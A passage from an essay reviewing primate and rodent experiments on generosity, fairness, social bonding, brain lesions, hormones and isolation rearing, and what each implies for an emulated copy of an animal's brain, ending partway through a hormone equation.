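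A chimpanzee with no partner present might still choose a shared reward because there is more food on that side. *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* reports an experiment that checked for this. The chimpanzees were very slightly more likely to choose the option that fed a partner, but the preference disappeared when the experimenters balanced the amount of food by adding a piece to the selfish side that the partner could not have. Tokens and paper wrapping should weaken this bias towards more food but might not remove it, because a colour that always brings out two parcels of food could become attractive in itself.

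Later work has not settled the debate. In *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, six chimpanzees made choices on a screen while their mother or offspring sat in the same compartment. They chose to feed both themselves and their relative 79% of the time. But when they could feed only themselves or only the relative, they fed themselves. In two experiments described in the University of Birmingham's *Chimpanzees are 'indifferent' when it comes to altruism*, chimpanzees could decide whether another got access to food, but gained nothing themselves either way. They were neither helpful nor spiteful.

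Chimpanzees seem more helpful when another individual visibly wants something. In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) found that semi-free-ranging chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human about as much as human infants did, with or without a reward. In a third experiment, the chimpanzees used a newly learned skill to let an unrelated chimpanzee reach food. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, a review, describes a similar test in which chimpanzees could pull out a peg to send a reward to another chimpanzee. They did this more often when the other was present and asking for it. The effect isn't consistent, though. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* lists an earlier experiment in which a partner's reaching for the food made no difference.

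Together, the chimpanzee experiments suggest that chimpanzees have a weak motive to help, which needs prompting. An emulated chimpanzee that inherited this motive might hand a dropped tool to someone reaching for it but pay no attention to whether anyone else had eaten.

### Fifteen species on one task

We may learn more about generosity from other primates than from chimpanzees, which get most of the attention because they are so closely related to us. Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, gave the same test to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including humans. Any member of a group could deliver valuable food to the others but could not get any for itself. The experimenters wanted to know which species would do this without being asked, and what those species had in common.

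The best predictor of unprompted giving, by far, was how much care infants receive from individuals other than their mothers. This care is extensive in marmosets and tamarins, small South American monkeys in which fathers and older siblings carry the young. Rhesus macaque mothers provide most of the care themselves. If the pattern is right, unprompted giving evolved along with shared infant care, and intelligence alone doesn't produce it. A marmoset's brain weighs a small fraction of a chimpanzee's, so a marmoset could be more generous as well as easier to emulate.

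The comparison has fewer independent cases than it seems to. According to *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014*, which re-examines the figures, the team tested only one group in 11 of the 15 species, so one unusually generous or nervous group would represent its whole species. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* adds that, apart from humans, all the cooperative breeders in the sample came from the marmoset and tamarin family. These monkeys may have inherited their generosity from a shared ancestor in which it evolved for some other reason. The magpie researchers regard the comparison as the most convincing evidence for the idea so far, which is fair, but it is close to a comparison between one family of monkeys and all the other species.

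Sociable species don't necessarily do better on such tests. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* reports that when experimenters gave tokens to gorillas, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, only the orangutans, the least gregarious of the great apes, consistently passed them to a partner on request. A follow-up tested two of those orangutans, which gradually began to take account of what a token was worth to the partner.

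### Cucumbers, grapes and fairness

Besides concern for others, a copy might inherit a sense of being treated unfairly. This would matter in practice, because the makers of several copies would constantly be giving some of them more than others. The claim that monkeys have such a sense comes mainly from a 2003 experiment by Sarah Brosnan and de Waal, in which brown capuchin monkeys handed a small rock back to the experimenter in exchange for food. Arab News' *Monkeys Know Life Isn't Fair, and It's Not Just Sour Grapes* reported that when both monkeys in a pair got cucumber, they completed the exchange about 95% of the time. The rate fell to 60% when the partner got a grape instead, and to 20% when the partner got a grape without doing any work. Some monkeys threw the cucumber away.

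The experiment had only five subjects, all female. Science News' *Unfair Trade* explains that the males had not seemed to mind in a preliminary trial. In a control condition, the monkeys also refused more often when the experimenter put a grape in the empty place next door, where no monkey could eat it. A simpler explanation than envy is that seeing a grape may put a monkey off cucumber.

Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, tested this explanation on data from 23 studies, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. Inequity aversion is their term for objecting to getting less than another. Using the original records for each animal, they modelled how the odds of refusing food changed with the conditions, allowing for differences between species, studies and individuals. The table converts their estimates into odds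 ratios, where 1 means no effect and 2 means the odds of refusing doubled.

| What changed | All species | Chimpanzees | Capuchins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner got a better deal | 1.29 | 0.93 | 1.45 |
| Better food was on show, whoever got it | 1.67 | 1.73 | 2.66 |
| A partner got a better deal, compared with better food only being on show | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.39 |

Only the 1.67 is statistically significant. The last row matters most because it isolates the effect of comparing oneself with a partner. Across all species that effect is almost exactly zero, so the animals were disappointed, but not noticeably more so when a partner did better. The capuchin figures are larger but come from few animals, so they don't rule out a modest effect.

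Ritov and colleagues acknowledge limits to this finding. They got data from 23 of 30 eligible studies, and they left out experiments on dogs, which have often shown a response to inequity, because those used a different measure. They also can't rule out an effect in one particular species. Their rhesus macaque data came from a single study, of 20 animals, that had reported inequity aversion. Brosnan still holds, in *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice* (2023), that some nonhuman species respond badly when a partner does better.

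Bonobos may dislike getting worse food than a partner. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier token experiment with six zoo bonobos and combined the two sets of results, giving nine animals and 2,027 trials. The odds that a bonobo would complete the exchange were about 3.25 times higher when its partner got the same food than when the partner got something better. The better food was visible throughout, so merely seeing it could not explain the difference.

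Radovanović and colleagues' second experiment repeated one on chimpanzees, in which either a person or a machine gave out the food, with or without a partner present. The chimpanzees had refused food more often when a person was responsible, whether or not there was a partner, as if they were disappointed in the person. The bonobos refused most often when a machine gave the better food to a partner, which fits inequity aversion. But when a person gave out the food, they did not refuse more often if a partner got the better food, although a person had also given out the food in the first experiment. The researchers say they have no plausible explanation. Only three bonobos were tested with the machine, so I would not rely much on this result alone.

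The evidence for reciprocity is stronger than the evidence for sensitivity to inequity. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys?* notes that repeated experiments have confirmed that capuchins share more with those who have shared with them, while results on inequity vary with small details of the set-up. In an experiment described in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory*, chimpanzees also made more generous choices after others had been generous to them. An emulated capuchin or chimpanzee would probably care more about what a particular partner had done for it than about whether the shares were equal.

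### One act, several motives

All of these experiments measure what an animal does, and the same act can come from very different motives. Ants share food too, as de Waal points out, but probably not from the urges that make a chimpanzee share. In one test, capuchins passed tokens to a monkey next door, and they kept passing them after the experimenters removed that monkey, as long as they could see the apparatus. They may have passed tokens because they liked doing it rather than to help.

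In Masserman's laboratory, a macaque that only couldn't bear the noise would behave just like one that minded what happened to its companion. The difference matters more for a copy than for the animal itself, because a copy of the first macaque might turn off the sound from the next enclosure, if it could, and go back to eating.

Better controls can rule out some motives, as the empty enclosure did for the Louisiana chimpanzees, but not all. Recordings from neurons that respond when another monkey gets a reward offer more direct evidence. A working emulation would also help, because an experimenter could start it many times from the same state, with and without a companion, and change one thing at a time. Living animals, by contrast, remember the last trial, get full, and are few in number. But researchers would have to choose which animal to copy before they could run these experiments.

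Failing a test is just as ambiguous. A chimpanzee that ignores its companion's empty tray may not care, may not have understood the apparatus, or may be thinking about its own food. Horner raised this kind of objection to the earlier experiments. Repeated negative results have made it less convincing as a general explanation, because it is unlikely that so many different designs all confused so many chimpanzees.

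### Kin, allies and neighbours

When primates do show concern for others, they are selective about it. Monkeys and apes take the side of relatives and friends in fights, and Silk and colleagues describe cooperation among nonhuman primates as mainly limited to kin and partners who return favours. The rhesus monkeys in Masserman's experiment held back more for familiar companions. Bonobos in the first of the 2025 experiments seemed to mind an unequal reward less when the partner was one they often groomed with, although Radovanović and colleagues warn that this result was unstable. There are exceptions, such as the chimpanzees that helped an unfamiliar human reach a stick, but that help took little effort and is very different from taking a stranger's side in a fight.

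Male chimpanzees attack members of neighbouring groups and sometimes kill them. They also occasionally band together to kill a member of their own group, and they kill infants. When Bryon and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2026, nobody had reported either kind of killing within bonobo groups, although bonobo males often squabble. A species can evidently have a high rate of minor aggression without a readiness to kill. The male chimpanzees that kill their neighbours also patrol together and share meat afterwards, so their loyalty and their violence may be hard to separate in an emulated brain.

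Bonobo groups often merge and forage together when they meet. Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck reported in 2023 that bonobos at Kokolopori also groomed, shared food and formed coalitions with members of another group. Those who cooperated most within their own group were also most inclined to cooperate outside it, and they tended to choose partners who were cooperative too. This is the best evidence that an ape's goodwill can extend past its own group, though it was goodwill towards particular individuals whom the bonobos had met many times.

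Some of this tolerance may come from circumstances. *Comparisons of between-group differentiation in male kinship between bonobos and chimpanzees* suggests that male bonobos have less reason to fight their neighbours because female bonobos are sexually receptive for longer, so each group already has plenty of receptive females. If so, a copied male bonobo might be tolerant only in a simulated world that kept those conditions. Upbringing could also matter, since two of the six bonobos in the 2025 experiments were raised by hand.

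Individuals of one species also differ. In Masserman's experiment, three of the 15 monkeys neither came to prefer the harmless chain nor went days without pulling either chain. Someone who scanned one of the 15 at random would have had a one-in-five chance of getting such an animal. One indifferent monkey hardly matters in a living troop, because the troop has other members, but if Templeton is right that experimenters would run a thousand copies of a scan at once, every copy would be indifferent.

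People are partial too, but they can also apply a rule to everyone, including strangers and themselves. De Waal, who usually stresses what humans share with other primates, thinks we "go radically further" in judging impartially. Carron (2015), in *Apes with a Moral Code?*, argues that apes could not hold a general rule against killing other apes because they can't recognise what very different situations have in common. Whether or not intelligence is the limit, no experiment described here has found a monkey or ape that cares about others regardless of who they are. The copy of our macaque would start out caring about her sister, a few allies and perhaps the keeper who feeds her, but not about people she doesn't know.

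## What changes when brains and genes are altered

It is rarely possible to tell from a monkey's choices why it made them, but researchers can get closer to the cause by altering the brain and watching which behaviours change. If a monkey stops favouring its companions after losing a particular group of cells, the preference depended on those cells, and a copy that omitted them would probably lack the preference too. These experiments are the closest anyone has come to testing a faulty copy, but they are an imperfect guide to a macaque emulation because the monkey studies involve very few animals and most of the more precise work uses mice or voles.

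### Rank after amygdala damage

In 1954, Rosvold, Mirsky and Pribram let a group of male rhesus monkeys settle into a hierarchy, then removed both amygdalae, almond-shaped structures in the temporal lobes, from each of the three highest-ranking animals in turn. Two had been aggressive leaders, and after surgery they fell in rank and became very submissive. The third kept his position. The experimenters suspected this was partly due to the other monkeys' behaviour, since he had no determined rival below him.

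A monkey can lose rank without losing the wish for it, so a fall in rank after amygdala damage doesn't show that the amygdala holds the dominance drive. An animal that no longer recognises a threat will lose fights it used to avoid or win. The surgery was also crude. Machado and Bachevalier (2006) class it among large removals of temporal lobe tissue, and describe the effects of amygdala damage on monkeys' social behaviour as "still controversial". Cutting or sucking out tissue also severs nerve fibres that pass through it between other regions, so some of the symptoms may come from broken connections between those regions.

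Surgeons can avoid this by injecting a toxin such as ibotenic acid, which kills nerve cells but spares passing fibres. When Nathan Emery and colleagues used it on the amygdalas of adult male macaques in 2001, the animals were friendlier and less cautious than normal monkeys with partners they had just met, but they did not become submissive. The amygdala may therefore contribute more to wariness of others than to a wish to outrank them. A copied macaque with a faulty amygdala might approach a hostile stranger and end up at the bottom of her group even though her drive for dominance was intact.

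Passing fibres could cause a similar problem in an emulation. If the software that maps connections failed to trace a bundle of long fibres through the amygdala, the copy could behave as if the regions at either end were damaged, even with every cell in those regions reproduced correctly.

### Juice for a partner

Michael Platt's laboratory at Duke University used macaques' willingness to work for juice to measure how much one monkey values another's reward. Two monkeys sit near each other, each with a juice tube at its mouth. One of them, the actor, learns which symbols on a screen deliver juice to itself, to its partner, to both or to neither. The actor then chooses between two symbols. Its choices are most informative when it gets the same amount of juice either way.

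*Neural Basis of Empathy and Its Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders (ASD)* (Platt, 2014) reports that monkeys preferred giving juice to a partner over giving it to no one, but preferred drinking alone over drinking together with the partner. Both preferences disappeared in control trials without a partner. So the monkeys cared what the partner got, but they favoured the partner getting juice only when they weren't drinking themselves. A faithful emulation would have both tendencies, and testing it on only one kind of choice would give the wrong idea of its character.

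Platt's group also had the actor monkeys inhale oxytocin, a hormone and neuromodulator. About two hours later, the actors gave the partner juice more often when the alternative was giving it to no one. Before that, though, when choosing between juice for themselves and juice for the partner, they chose themselves more often than usual. In free encounters among seven monkeys, oxytocin made low-ranking monkeys more responsive to the other animal's behaviour and high-ranking ones more consistent in their own. Increasing simulated oxytocin to make an emulated macaque kinder might therefore also make it greedier.

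In 2013 the laboratory published recordings from single neurons in two actors as they made these choices. The 85 neurons sampled in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, mainly signalled juice that the actor itself received. The 101 in the anterior cingulate sulcus, a groove on the inner surface of each hemisphere, mainly signalled juice the actor had missed, whether it went to the partner or to nobody. Of the 81 in the anterior cingulate gyrus, the ridge beside the groove, some responded when the partner got juice, and others when either monkey did.

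The neurons in the gyrus respond differently when the partner drinks than when nobody drinks. The monkey itself gets no juice in either case, so its brain represents the partner's reward. That doesn't establish goodwill, because a monkey would need the same information to begrudge its partner a drink. Recordings also can't show whether a monkey would stop being generous without these neurons, as *Anterior cingulate cortex*, a commentary on later work, points out.

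Neurons with social and non-social roles can also sit side by side. Chang, Brent and colleagues (2014), in *Neuroethology of Primate Social Behavior*, describe recordings from monkeys that chose between amounts of juice and pictures of other monkeys. Juice mostly determined the choices, yet about half the neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex carried information about the pictures and only about 20% about the juice. The two sets were intermingled but overlapped little. An emulation that modelled only the picture neurons badly might therefore have a normal interest in juice and an abnormal one in other monkeys.

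### Damage that blocks new preferences

In *The anterior cingulate cortex is necessary for forming prosocial preferences*, Basile, Schafroth and colleagues (2020) destroyed much of this region in three of six male rhesus monkeys to test whether it was needed. They used ibotenic acid, which should have spared the nerve fibres passing through the region.

Their task was simpler than Platt's because the actor considered only one offer at a time. A shape appeared in the middle of a screen, and the actor had to look at it for 0.2 seconds. The shape then rotated to one of three angles, which indicated whether the juice on offer was for the actor, the partner or neither. To accept, the actor kept looking for another 0.7 seconds until a target appeared nearer the edge of the screen, and then looked at the target. The juice came less than a second later, and the actor had another second to watch the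 partner. To refuse, the actor looked away and then had to wait five seconds.

Half of the offers were for the actor itself, to keep it working. The measure of generosity was how much more often the actor accepted offers for the partner than offers for neither, since it got nothing either way. The sound of the juice valves couldn't influence its choices, because the valves sat in a soundproofed box and the equipment played the same recorded click after every accepted offer.

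All six monkeys favoured the partner before surgery. The first two columns of the table give the difference between the two acceptance rates, in percentage points. The intact monkeys had a rest period instead of surgery.

| | Before | Afterwards, with the familiar shape | Afterwards, with a new shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact monkeys | 11 | 14 | Two of three favoured the partner |
| Monkeys with cingulate damage | 13 | 6 | None of three favoured the partner |

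The monkeys with damage kept a weaker version of the preference they already had, but they never acquired one for the new shape in 40 sessions. Before surgery, a typical monkey had needed about 20. By the end of the first session, however, the monkeys with damage preferred the offers of juice for themselves, and they went on to accept 97% of them. Even a test of generosity might miss this fault in a copy if the experimenters used only symbols the animal had learned before the scan.

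Basile and colleagues suggest that the preference survived as a habit, with the old shape having become attractive in itself. If so, an adult copy with a faulty cingulate cortex might keep favouring her sister but never come to favour a companion she met after the scan.

The result needs repeating because each group had only three animals. One of the intact monkeys also failed to develop a preference with the new shape, and the drop from 13 points to 6 was not quite statistically significant. Oddly, in control sessions where a measuring cylinder took the partner's place, two of the monkeys with damage developed a small but reliable tendency to give juice to the cylinder. Basile and colleagues raise the possibility that the damage impaired the ability to connect a reward with whoever received it. If so, the monkeys may still have had a motive to help but lacked the knowledge to act on it.

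Platt's group found a similar effect by temporarily silencing the cingulate gyrus with the drug muscimol. One monkey watched another eat coloured balls of gelatine, some sweet and some bitter. Observers normally came to look more at the colour the other monkey had enjoyed, but not when the gyrus was silenced. Silencing the insula, a region involved in taste, instead blocked what monkeys learned by tasting the balls themselves. Silencing the gyrus after the monkeys had learned the preference also disrupted it, whereas Basile and colleagues' monkeys partly kept theirs. The two results may be compatible, since Platt's monkeys had only just learned their preference and their brains had no time to adjust to the silencing.

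Experiments on rodents make the monkey result more likely to be real. Basile and colleagues report that rats become more willing to shock a companion when researchers silence the same region, so that region may have helped hold Masserman's monkeys back. Rats and mice also prefer to feed a companion. *Sharing Positive Affective States Amongst Rodents* traces this preference to neurons that run from the amygdala to part of the frontal cortex.

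### A need for company in the hypothalamus

An animal has to want company before it has a companion to feed. In mice, this more basic motive depends on cells in the hypothalamus, where the two-subsystem theory would place it. *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard. The researchers housed adult female mice alone for up to five days and then reunited them with their sisters. The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent together afterwards, as a hungrier animal eats more. An hour of company satisfied the need that had built up over five days.

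The researchers found two groups of neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus. One group, the isolation neurons, was active while a mouse was alone and went quiet as soon as company arrived. The other group, the reunion neurons, did the reverse. Some reunion neurons connect directly to the isolation neurons and probably inhibit them. Neither hunger nor physical restraint activated either group, so they don't simply respond to stress.

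Liu and colleagues then engineered the cells so that light could switch them on or off. When they switched on the isolation neurons, mice that already had plenty of company sought more of it. The mice also avoided a chamber where these neurons were switched on, which suggests that the activity is unpleasant. Mice that had been alone spent less time with their sisters if the researchers switched the isolation neurons off or the reunion neurons on. This is unusually good evidence that a social motive depends on particular cells, because the researchers could both strengthen and weaken the motive.

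Even these few cells have several functions. Some of their branches run to the habenula, a region involved in unpleasant states, and stimulating these branches made mice avoid a place without making them more sociable. Stimulating other branches, which run to a part of the hypothalamus that controls appetite, made the mice eat less. A copy with the right cells but one missing branch might seek company normally but not mind being alone.

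How strongly isolation neurons respond may matter more than how many there are. Of the six mouse strains in the study, FVB sought company most strongly after isolation, while the common laboratory strain C57 was only moderately affected. After three days alone, the two strains had similar numbers of isolation neurons, but the neurons were more active in FVB mice. An emulation could therefore contain all these neurons and still be less sociable than the original if its builders set the neurons' activity too low.

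Switching off the reunion neurons did not make mice spend longer with their sisters. It should have if these cells alone signalled that a mouse had had enough company. Mice may have another way of becoming satisfied, or Liu and colleagues may have failed to reach all the cells.

The circuit relies heavily on touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated barrier, but could hardly touch them, behaved afterwards as if they had been alone. Isolated mice sought less company after running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, but not after running through a bare tunnel. If macaques have a similar circuit, a copy of a macaque's brain without a working sense of touch might keep craving company even in a crowded simulated enclosure.

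That condition is far from certain. The experiments included only females, because males fight or try to mate after isolation. C57 mice showed no preference for the cloth tunnel, so touch may matter less even in other mice. Monkeys depend much more on sight than mice do, and may well detect company differently.

### One receptor more, one receptor fewer

Attachment to one individual differs from a general need for company. Ordinary laboratory mice don't form lasting attachments as adults, so researchers study these bonds in voles. Prairie voles live in long-term pairs, while the closely related meadow voles are solitary and promiscuous. Prairie voles have more receptors for vasopressin, a neuromodulator similar to oxytocin, in the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward system.

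In *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species* (2004), Lim, Wang and colleagues used a virus to add the prairie vole's receptor gene to the ventral pallidum of 11 adult male meadow voles. This gave the males about three times as many receptors there as controls had, roughly the number in a prairie vole. Each male spent 24 hours with a receptive female, then had three hours in which he could sit with her or with an unfamiliar female. All 11 spent more time huddled against their partner than against the other female. So did 12 of the 20 control males, which had received an unrelated gene or an injection that missed the target. That is about the number expected by chance. The extra receptors did not make the males more affectionate towards strangers.

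The added receptor worked through a reward system that the voles already had. When Lim and colleagues blocked one type of dopamine receptor before the 24 hours together, the males no longer preferred their partners. The males also didn't take on every prairie vole behavior. They approached pups sooner than controls did, but were no quicker to retrieve them and spent no more time licking or huddling with them. Pair bonding and fatherly care seem to depend on partly separate circuits, so an emulation could lose one and keep the other.

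Because these voles were already adults, most of their wiring was in place before they gained the new receptors. Two voles with very similar neural connections can therefore differ in whether they form a lasting preference for a partner. Similarly, in roundworms, variants of a receptor gene called *npr-1* affect whether the animals gather in groups. Lim and colleagues cautioned that "a single gene does not act alone" in controlling complex social behaviour.

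Prairie voles can form pair bonds without a working oxytocin receptor, even though oxytocin once looked equally important to bonding. Its receptors are denser in the reward circuits of prairie voles than in those of promiscuous montane voles, as *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* describes, and drugs that block them stop adult prairie voles from forming a preference for a partner. But Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, bred three lines of prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptor. After a week with a partner, males and females in all three lines preferred to huddle with that partner, and most attacked strangers of the opposite sex, as normal voles do. They also cared for their young, although fewer pups born to mutant mothers survived and the survivors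 weighed less, probably because the mothers released less milk.

The blocking drugs may also have affected unintended receptors. Oxytocin can also act through the vasopressin receptor, which may have been enough to sustain bonding. Or the voles' brains may have compensated for the missing oxytocin receptor during development. Berendzen and colleagues found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin to suggest compensation, but could not rule out subtler changes. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* notes that oxytocin and its receptor are already present in the developing brain and may help to organise its circuits, so losing the receptor before birth could well have different effects from blocking it in an adult.

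Which of these explanations is right matters for copying a brain. An adult copy would come from an animal whose brain developed with all its receptors. If the builders left one out, the copy would resemble an adult vole on a blocking drug and might lose the motive at once. A copy that grew up without the receptor would be more like the mutant voles. It might develop a substitute, provided that the emulation also reproduced how a growing brain compensates. But if the drugs worked by acting on other receptors, either copy might have the motive without this one.

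The substitute, if there is one, isn't perfect. *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (2026) found that female voles without the receptor were less friendly than normal when they first investigated an unfamiliar male, and their nucleus accumbens, a reward area, was less active. Their affection for a partner still grew with time. Males without the receptor were friendlier than normal towards unfamiliar females. Checking only whether the voles eventually formed pairs would have missed both changes.

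The case for vasopressin is stronger, but most of the evidence is of the same kind that proved misleading for oxytocin. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which blocking vasopressin receptors, or reducing their number in the ventral pallidum, impaired bonding in males. Berendzen and colleagues propose breeding voles without the vasopressin receptor, which would show whether the motive to bond has a backup for vasopressin too.

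### Evidence from macaques and people

Some of the vole findings have parallels in primates. Lim and colleagues note that marmosets, which live in pairs, have more vasopressin receptors in this part of the brain than promiscuous primates do. This is only a correlation, like the one that made oxytocin receptors look essential in voles.

Chang and colleagues describe a stretch of DNA that varies among rhesus macaques and controls the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that removes serotonin after neurons release it. Macaques with a short version of this stretch spend less time looking at other monkeys' eyes, and their pupils widen more when they see a dominant monkey's face. They also take fewer risks just after seeing such a face. Among free-ranging macaques, those at the centre of the grooming network were less likely to carry the rarer versions of both this gene and another serotonin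 gene. These genes don't determine how sociable a monkey is, but the findings suggest that an emulation with the wrong serotonin settings might be noticeably bolder or more timid than the original animal.

Most of the direct evidence in people comes from patients with electrodes in their brains, such as the cases of shame and extreme generosity that Chen and Macosko cite. These patients were few and already ill, and an electric current also excites fibres that pass near the electrode. Doctors are also more likely to publish a case in which stimulation made a patient suddenly generous than one in which it did nothing. In macaques, Platt's group's early attempts to alter generosity with electrical stimulation had no effect, possibly because of the electrodes' position or the pattern of current, and the group switched to oxytocin.

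## What upbringing, hormones and company contribute

Researchers have also changed how monkeys treat one another by changing who they grow up with or live among, without altering their brains or genes. These results are relevant to whether a copy of an adult's brain would turn out like a copy from the same species that had to be raised.

### Monkeys raised alone

In the 1960s, Harry Harlow's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin raised rhesus monkeys from birth in chambers where they couldn't see, hear or touch another monkey. *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys* (Harlow and Suomi, 1971) describes daily playroom sessions between pairs of monkeys isolated for six months and normal monkeys of the same age. Over eight months of testing, the isolates explored, approached others, made threats and played less than the normal monkeys. *Experimental Psychopathology in Nonhuman Primates*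 (McKinney, Suomi and Harlow, 1975) reports that adult isolates would readily attack a newborn, which normal monkeys rarely do, or pick a fight with a dominant male. Three months of isolation had only passing effects.

Isolation harmed the monkeys' intelligence much less than their social behavior. *Development of Social Behavior in an Adult Total Isolate Rhesus Monkey* (Strongin, Gluck and Frank, 1977) notes that monkeys raised in isolation do about as well as others on all but complex learning tasks. An emulation raised alone might therefore pass most tests of skill and still be dangerous around others.

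Isolation may have stopped the social motives from forming, or left them in place but hidden by fear. Some evidence favours fear. After about five months in the playroom, the isolates began to play with each other. They also threatened each other, but not the normal monkeys, who often attacked them. In a pilot study that McKinney and colleagues describe, four disturbed monkeys received the antipsychotic drug chlorpromazine, and within eight weeks some had begun to play and explore each other a little. The drug may have made them less afraid. However, monkeys isolated for a whole year showed no recovery in the playroom, so longer deprivation may do a different kind of damage.

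Maternal care could also appear late. Most females that had grown up in isolation ignored or abused their first babies, and several killed them. But the babies kept trying to cling, and from the fourth month those that succeeded were punished less than the babies of normal mothers. Their mothers treated later babies adequately or well. Harlow and Suomi credit the first babies with curing their mothers, though the mothers that let their babies cling may have been less disturbed to begin with.

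The best recovery came when Harlow and Suomi put four male six-month isolates with four normal females only three months old, an age at which monkeys cling to others and don't attack them. The isolates huddled in a corner at first, and the females went over and held on to them. Within a week in the home cages the isolates were clinging back, and within two weeks they were playing. By the age of one they explored and played about as much as the females. They also wrestled and mock-bit as young males normally do. The females had only played chasing games, so the males had nobody to copy this from, and company seems to have brought out a disposition they already had.

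The experiment had only four isolates and no untreated control group, but isolates in earlier experiments had never recovered nearly as well. Isolates with poorer company recovered less. Four others that lived with heated cloth dummies and then with each other became calmer and played clumsily, but hardly improved over the next six months. A raised copy whose only companions were crude simulated monkeys might stop improving at a similar stage.

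Recovery in adults may be narrower. Strongin and colleagues housed an 11-year-old female, who had spent her first nine months in isolation, with an infant for 20 weeks. Social behaviour rose from 0.7% of her recorded behaviour in the first four weeks to 16.6% in the last four. She groomed the infant, slept beside it, and also socialised with an unfamiliar infant. But when the experimenters moved her in with six other adult isolates, her social behaviour fell to zero for the first two weeks. The study followed only one animal, and the six adults were disturbed themselves, which made them difficult to socialise with.

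Larger studies have used milder conditions. *Primate Evidence on the Late Health Effects of Early Life Adversity* (Conti, Hansman and colleagues, 2012) analysed the health records of 231 rhesus monkeys randomly assigned at birth to grow up with their mothers, with peers, or with a dummy mother and some contact with peers. Growing up without a mother harmed their health in ways that later normal company did not undo. Health is only indirect evidence about motives, though. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* (Zhang, 2017) reviews behavioural studies in which deprived monkeys tended to become more aggressive, less affiliative and low-ranking as adults. Zhang adds that modern peer-rearing methods may avoid these effects. A raised copy might therefore not need a simulated mother.

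### Learning to make peace

The character of an animal's companions can matter too. Stumptail macaques often reconcile, meaning that opponents have a friendly reunion soon after a fight, but rhesus macaques rarely do. In *Modification of Reconciliation Behavior Through Social Experience*, de Waal and Johanowicz (1993) housed juveniles of the two species together for five months and then observed the rhesus monkeys among their own kind. The share of fights after which these monkeys reconciled had roughly tripled. The increase had been gradual, and it lasted after the stumptails had gone. A control group of rhesus monkeys, matched for age and sex, went through the same procedure without stumptails, so growing older or getting used to the surroundings doesn't explain the result.

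It is less clear what the juveniles had acquired. In *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source*, de Waal (2004) explains that the stumptails dominated the mixed groups and that physical aggression was rare. The rhesus monkeys may have come to value peace with their companions more, or they may have wanted it all along and learned that approaching an opponent was safe. Afterwards they lived with others that had had the same experience, so we can't tell whether a single conciliatory rhesus monkey would stay conciliatory in an ordinary group.

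### The baboons of Forest Troop

*A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* (Sapolsky and Share, 2004) reports a similar effect on wild males that had grown up elsewhere. Forest Troop, a group of olive baboons in Kenya's Masai Mara reserve, lived near a tourist lodge with a rubbish pit, where its more aggressive males competed with a neighbouring troop for food. In 1983, infected meat in the pit started an outbreak of tuberculosis that killed all of these males, who made up 46% of the troop's adult males, but no other members of the troop. Male baboons change troops at adolescence, so by 1993 every adult male in Forest Troop had arrived after the outbreak. These newcomers still behaved much as the less aggressive survivors had.

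Sapolsky and Share compared ten of Forest Troop's males, observed between 1993 and 1996, with 50 others: 31 from a second troop and 19 from Forest Troop before the outbreak. The overall rate of aggression was similar, although de Waal's essay credits the troop with "reduced aggression". The rate of contests over rank was also similar, and the top male kept his position for about a year in either case. The males differed in whom they challenged. In the comparison groups, about 80% of contests were between males more than two ranks apart, which usually means that a high-ranking male is harassing a weak one. The later Forest Troop males did this less and competed more with their near equals. They also attacked females less, and they groomed with females more than males in the second troop did. They seem to have kept their drive for dominance but used it differently.

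Sapolsky and Share doubt that mild males had simply chosen a mild troop, because five newcomers to Forest Troop attacked females and pushed them off feeding places as often as 12 newcomers elsewhere did. Forest Troop's females, however, groomed newcomers sooner and more often than females elsewhere did, whether or not the newcomers had behaved well. The troop also had two females for every male, which could have left males with less to fight over. But in five published studies of baboon troops with at least that many females per male, behaviour looked more like that of the comparison groups than that of Forest Troop.

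These are reasonable answers, but they come from a single troop that nobody watched closely between 1986 and 1993. The tests on dominance also counted each male in each year as a separate case, so the same few animals counted more than once and the differences look more certain than they are.

### What a simulated body would have to supply

Before the outbreak, low-ranking males in Forest Troop had higher resting levels of cortisol, a stress hormone from the adrenal glands, than high-ranking males did, but in the 1990s they didn't. Their cortisol seems to have depended more on how others treated them than on rank itself. Sapolsky and Share also darted males with a drug that causes anxiety. It made low-ranking males more anxious in the second troop but not in Forest Troop. Evidently, the same drug can affect brains with different social histories differently, and a copy of an adult brain should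 inherit the original's sensitivity to it.

Testosterone and rank affect each other. In male rhesus monkeys, testosterone tends to rise after a victory over rivals and fall after a serious defeat, and higher testosterone can make a male readier to compete. These effects vary in strength with the species and the situation. They probably matter less for our macaque, because a female's rank depends mainly on her family.

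A simple equation shows what the simulation would need. If h is the amount of a hormone in the blood, then

h(t+1) = (1 − k)h(t) + r(t),

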